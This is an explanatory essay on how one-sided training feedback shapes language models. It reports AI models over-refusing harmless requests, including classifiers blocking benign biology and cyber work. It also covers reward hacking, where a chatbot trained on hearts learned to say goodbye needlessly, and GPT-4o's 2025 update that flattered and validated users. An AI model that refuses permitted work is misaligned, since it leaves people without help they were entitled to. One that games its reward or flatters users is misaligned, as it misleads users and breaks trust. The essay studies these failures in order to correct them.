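Safety training often shows a model harmful requests followed by refusals, and these examples also fit more than one rule. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained versions of a chat model with between 0% and 100% of their safety data and tested them on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. As the amount of safety data grew, false refusals on these prompts rose from 15% to 27%. On ordinary prompts, false refusals stayed very rare, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. The average helpfulness score did not fall, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the change.

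López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, ran a much more lopsided experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 requests for political propaganda or manipulation, each followed by a refusal, and included no harmless requests. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
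| Unsafe answers on three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

The training prompts were all political, but the refusals spread well beyond politics. That makes the second row hard to interpret, because a model that refused everything would give no unsafe answers. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the gain in safety from the rise in false refusals.

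A training step on one prompt also changes the model's outputs for other prompts, especially prompts that the model treats as similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to this spillover. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time and a harmless look-alike 2% of the time. Training on the harmful request adds 5 to the log-odds of refusing it and, through the spillover, 3 to the log-odds of refusing the look-alike. The model now refuses the harmful request 99% of the time and the look-alike 29%.

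The spillover also works in reverse. Training the model to answer the look-alike might then subtract 4 from the log-odds of refusing it and 2.4 from the log-odds of refusing the harmful request. The model would then refuse the look-alike less than 1% of the time and the harmful request 93% of the time. A remedy that uses harmless look-alikes should therefore make the model slightly less safe.

### Bare refusals and reasons

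The wording of the refusals matters as much as their number. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into two parts, a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and the reason that followed it. They trained base models on a mixture of general instructions and one of three versions of the safety examples. This is how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered the safe prompts in XSTest:

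| Safety examples | Stock sentence only | Stock sentence and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

No version in the table complied with more than 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Going from 256 to 2,048 bare refusals therefore improved safety on that test by about 2 points at most, while compliance with harmless requests fell by 32 points. For the other three models, it fell by between 10 and 15 points.

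Kim and Kim suspected that models learn to associate the stock sentence with particular words. To test this, they compared models trained only on reasons with models that also saw the stock sentence in examples involving one keyword. With "steal" as the keyword, Mistral-7B's compliance with harmless questions about stealing fell from 68% to 40%, while its compliance with harmless questions about drugs fell only from 82% to 78%. Similarly, a model might associate the flags on wrong doses with the word "milligrams".

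A more specific reason helps the model connect the refusal with the harmful act. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of the safe prompts when the reasons named the harmful act in the request, compared with 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". It also complied with slightly more harmful requests with the specific reasons, at 4–5% instead of 2–3%. Users' written complaints have a similar advantage over a thumbs-down alone.

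Moving the stock sentence from the beginning of the response to the end raised compliance with safe prompts from 39% to 60%. A model that starts with "I'm sorry" is committed to refusing before it has written anything about the request. This fits *Think Before Refusal* (2025), which trains models to reflect on whether a request is safe before refusing it.

### Harmless look-alikes with helpful answers

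The most direct remedy is to add the missing positive labels. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes collecting "borderline" prompts, which closely resemble harmful ones but should get a helpful answer. Meta used a higher proportion of them in the hardest risk areas.

López-Ávila and colleagues tested the effect of such prompts. They had a model turn each harmful political request into a pair on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless, such as a request for propaganda about an election and a request for facts about it. They then added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data and tested the trained model on 1,539 new pairs. False refusals of harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and correct refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless requests but failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones, so whether the change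 is worthwhile depends on how harmful those 64 answers are.

In this experiment, training raised the probability of a refusal on harmful prompts and used a KL penalty on harmless ones to keep the model close to its original behavior. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers to the harmless prompts from an outside dataset with answers the model had written itself, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, though unsafe answers became slightly more common. The two datasets also differed in how carefully the researchers had checked them, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

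*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for harmless prompts that seem dangerous. One language model writes such a prompt, and a second tries to judge whether it is unsafe. The prompt is kept only if at least one model from a test group refuses it and a final check confirms that it is harmless. The resulting 16,000 prompts cover 44 kinds of risk. Of the 29 models tested, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully answered fewer than half of the test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 answered 87.5%. These rates exaggerate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers had selected prompts that models refuse. Model size made no consistent difference. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied 78% of the time, and one with 405 billion complied 56% of the time.

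Zhang and colleagues then trained base models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 of their own. Llama-3-8B's score for useful answers to harmless prompts rose from 57% to 99% on their test and from 45% to 65% on a test by other researchers. Its safety scores did not fall. The second gain is better evidence because the same process produced the training examples and the first test.

Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, so a model that answered everything partially, with warnings, would score 100% on both. Their training answers also follow a template that separates safe from unsafe readings of the request and ends by urging caution. The scores therefore can't show whether a model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or has only learned to add caveats to every answer.

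Adding safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples while training models on mathematics. Better safety usually came with more over-refusal, but with one noisy dataset, adding safety examples made the models less safe. With a cleaner dataset, a few examples greatly reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes made successful attacks more common again.

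### Refusals with a different cause

Some recent models refuse a large share of harmless technical requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of attempts at 12 benign biology prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases, while three other models refused none.

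These figures are not evidence about skewed training, because Fable 5's refusals on the rare-disease questions were empty responses from a block that acted before the model wrote anything. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, found a similar cause. Fable 5 refused 80% of the benchmark's items, and the later Fable 5.1 refused 41%. Across four Claude models, 99.4% of refusals came from safety classifiers that screen for cyberattacks and also block some harmless work to leave a safety margin. Retraining the language model on harmless look-alikes would not change what a separate classifier blocks, so a developer should find out which component is refusing before choosing a remedy.

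### Training on hearts

A signal that leans toward approval causes different problems. Han and colleagues' use of heart reactions to train Meta AI is the clearest case, because they varied the signal's strength and tested the results on real users.

They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and related to lasting satisfaction. Hearts were a slightly better predictor than thumbs-up of whether users would stay. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

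The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts was at first very accurate. They used it to score answers from ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to earn hearts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts when users tried those versions.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness (a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

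| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages, approximately | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The highest weight increased hearts by 28%, or 28 more per 100,000 messages. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Its safety score fell somewhat at both weights.

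Han and colleagues chose hearts as a training signal because hearts predicted that users would return, but training on them made the chatbot say goodbye more often. Users often send a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one, and the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the version trained most strongly on hearts kept saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

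A reward model can therefore predict users' reactions well and still be a poor training target. The ten earlier versions had no incentive to say goodbye without a reason, so the correlation of 0.95 could not show what would happen once a model had one. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this.

The reward model also tended to score refusals low, even valid ones, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has declined their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The experiment with political requests had the opposite problem, because every label favored refusing. Both cases needed a second source of labels to provide the feedback missing from the first.

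### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says such ratings can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish results for each change separately, so how much the ratings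 contributed is unknown. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not publish the ratio of likes to dislikes either, so the feedback may not have been skewed toward one label. But the signal leaned toward approval in another way, because a user who is wrong can give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them and a thumbs-down to one that disagrees. Both labels then push the model toward flattery.

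OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the fault. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

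The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when test results are good.

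### The case for prohibitions

Cheng sees flattery as a reason to learn less from what people prefer and more from what they reject. When raters choose the better of two answers, they weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why, but their choice records only which answer won. A model therefore learns simpler features that predict the choice, such as agreement with the user. Cheng cites research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues in which raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. Cheng thinks more comparisons can't solve this, because each one leaves out the same information.

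Cheng argues that errors, unlike preferences, can be identified without knowing what the user would have liked. For example, anyone can check the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. A list of such errors can grow without its items conflicting, and the model's general ability fills in what the list doesn't cover. Cheng compares this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it.

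The argument is most convincing in the form Cheng proposes, which uses prohibitions for checkable faults and preferences for qualities such as tone. A false answer would then count as false even if the user loved it. In the GPT-4o case, a fixed penalty for endorsing false claims would have stayed the same however much users enjoyed the endorsement.

Popper's comparison also shows the main difficulty. Refuting one theory leaves many others possible, just as three flagged doses leave four rules possible. A flag alone doesn't show what was wrong with the answer, so someone has to decide that before turning the flag into a prohibition.

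Most of Cheng's evidence comes from methods where researchers avoided this difficulty because they knew what each negative label meant. Cheng also relies on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and revise its own answers using written principles.

| Method | Source of the negative labels | What else guided the model |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty-only mathematics training | A program that checked every answer | Fresh samples, many of them already right |
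| D2O | Annotators who marked answers as unsafe | Its own answers, written under moral instructions |
| NPO | Text that researchers chose for forgetting | In the best results, ordinary training on text to keep |
| KTO | Existing datasets of human preferences | Answers marked as good |
| Constitutional AI | A model applying written principles | Its own revised answers |

None of these used complaints from users of a released product. KTO is also weak support for the claim that rejections are more informative. Cheng interprets KTO's weights as a sign that bad labels should have more influence, but KTO's designers recommend giving good examples equal or slightly greater total weight for most tasks.

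Cheng's claim that errors don't depend on context fits facts such as capital cities better than it fits safety. A dose that is right for an adult may be dangerous for a child. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information as a choice for each product, not an objective fact. A general assistant might write a campaign speech that a civics tutor should refuse to write.

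Prohibitions can also conflict. One safety test prompt in *Llama 2* comes from someone who claims to run an emergency room and asks how suicidal patients might outsmart the staff. Refusing could endanger patients if the claim is true, and answering could endanger them if it is false. A rule against helping people harm themselves would require the model to refuse, while a rule against withholding safety information from medical staff would require it to answer.

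A model can avoid every listed fault and still not be useful. A refusal breaks few prohibitions, so adding more prohibitions rules out other answers but still allows refusal. Both the model trained on political refusals and the version of BlenderBot 3 that overused its stock reply had this problem.

Cheng could respond that needless refusal is a fault and belongs on the list. That is reasonable, but someone then has to identify which requests deserve an answer and judge whether the answer is good enough. "Don't withhold a correct dose" is a demand to give the correct dose, phrased as a prohibition. Mathematics avoids this problem because a program can mark everything except a right answer as wrong. The prohibitions therefore fully describe success, which user flags do not.

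Negative feedback can also cause flattery, because a thumbs-down on an unwelcome correction teaches a model to agree with the user. Preferences can teach a model to disagree if the data include enough cases in which the correct answer contradicts the user and raters choose it. Both outcomes depend on whether the person or program giving the label can tell that the user is wrong.

Cheng has informally observed that more capable models write shorter, denser answers, and takes this as a sign that they have learned what to leave out. Cheng also reports that Claude, which Anthropic trained with Constitutional AI, flatters users less than models trained mainly on preferences. But these models differ in many other ways. A fairer test would train two copies of one model on the same product's log, one on the likes and the other on the flags, then count how often each agrees with users' false claims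 and how often each refuses harmless requests.
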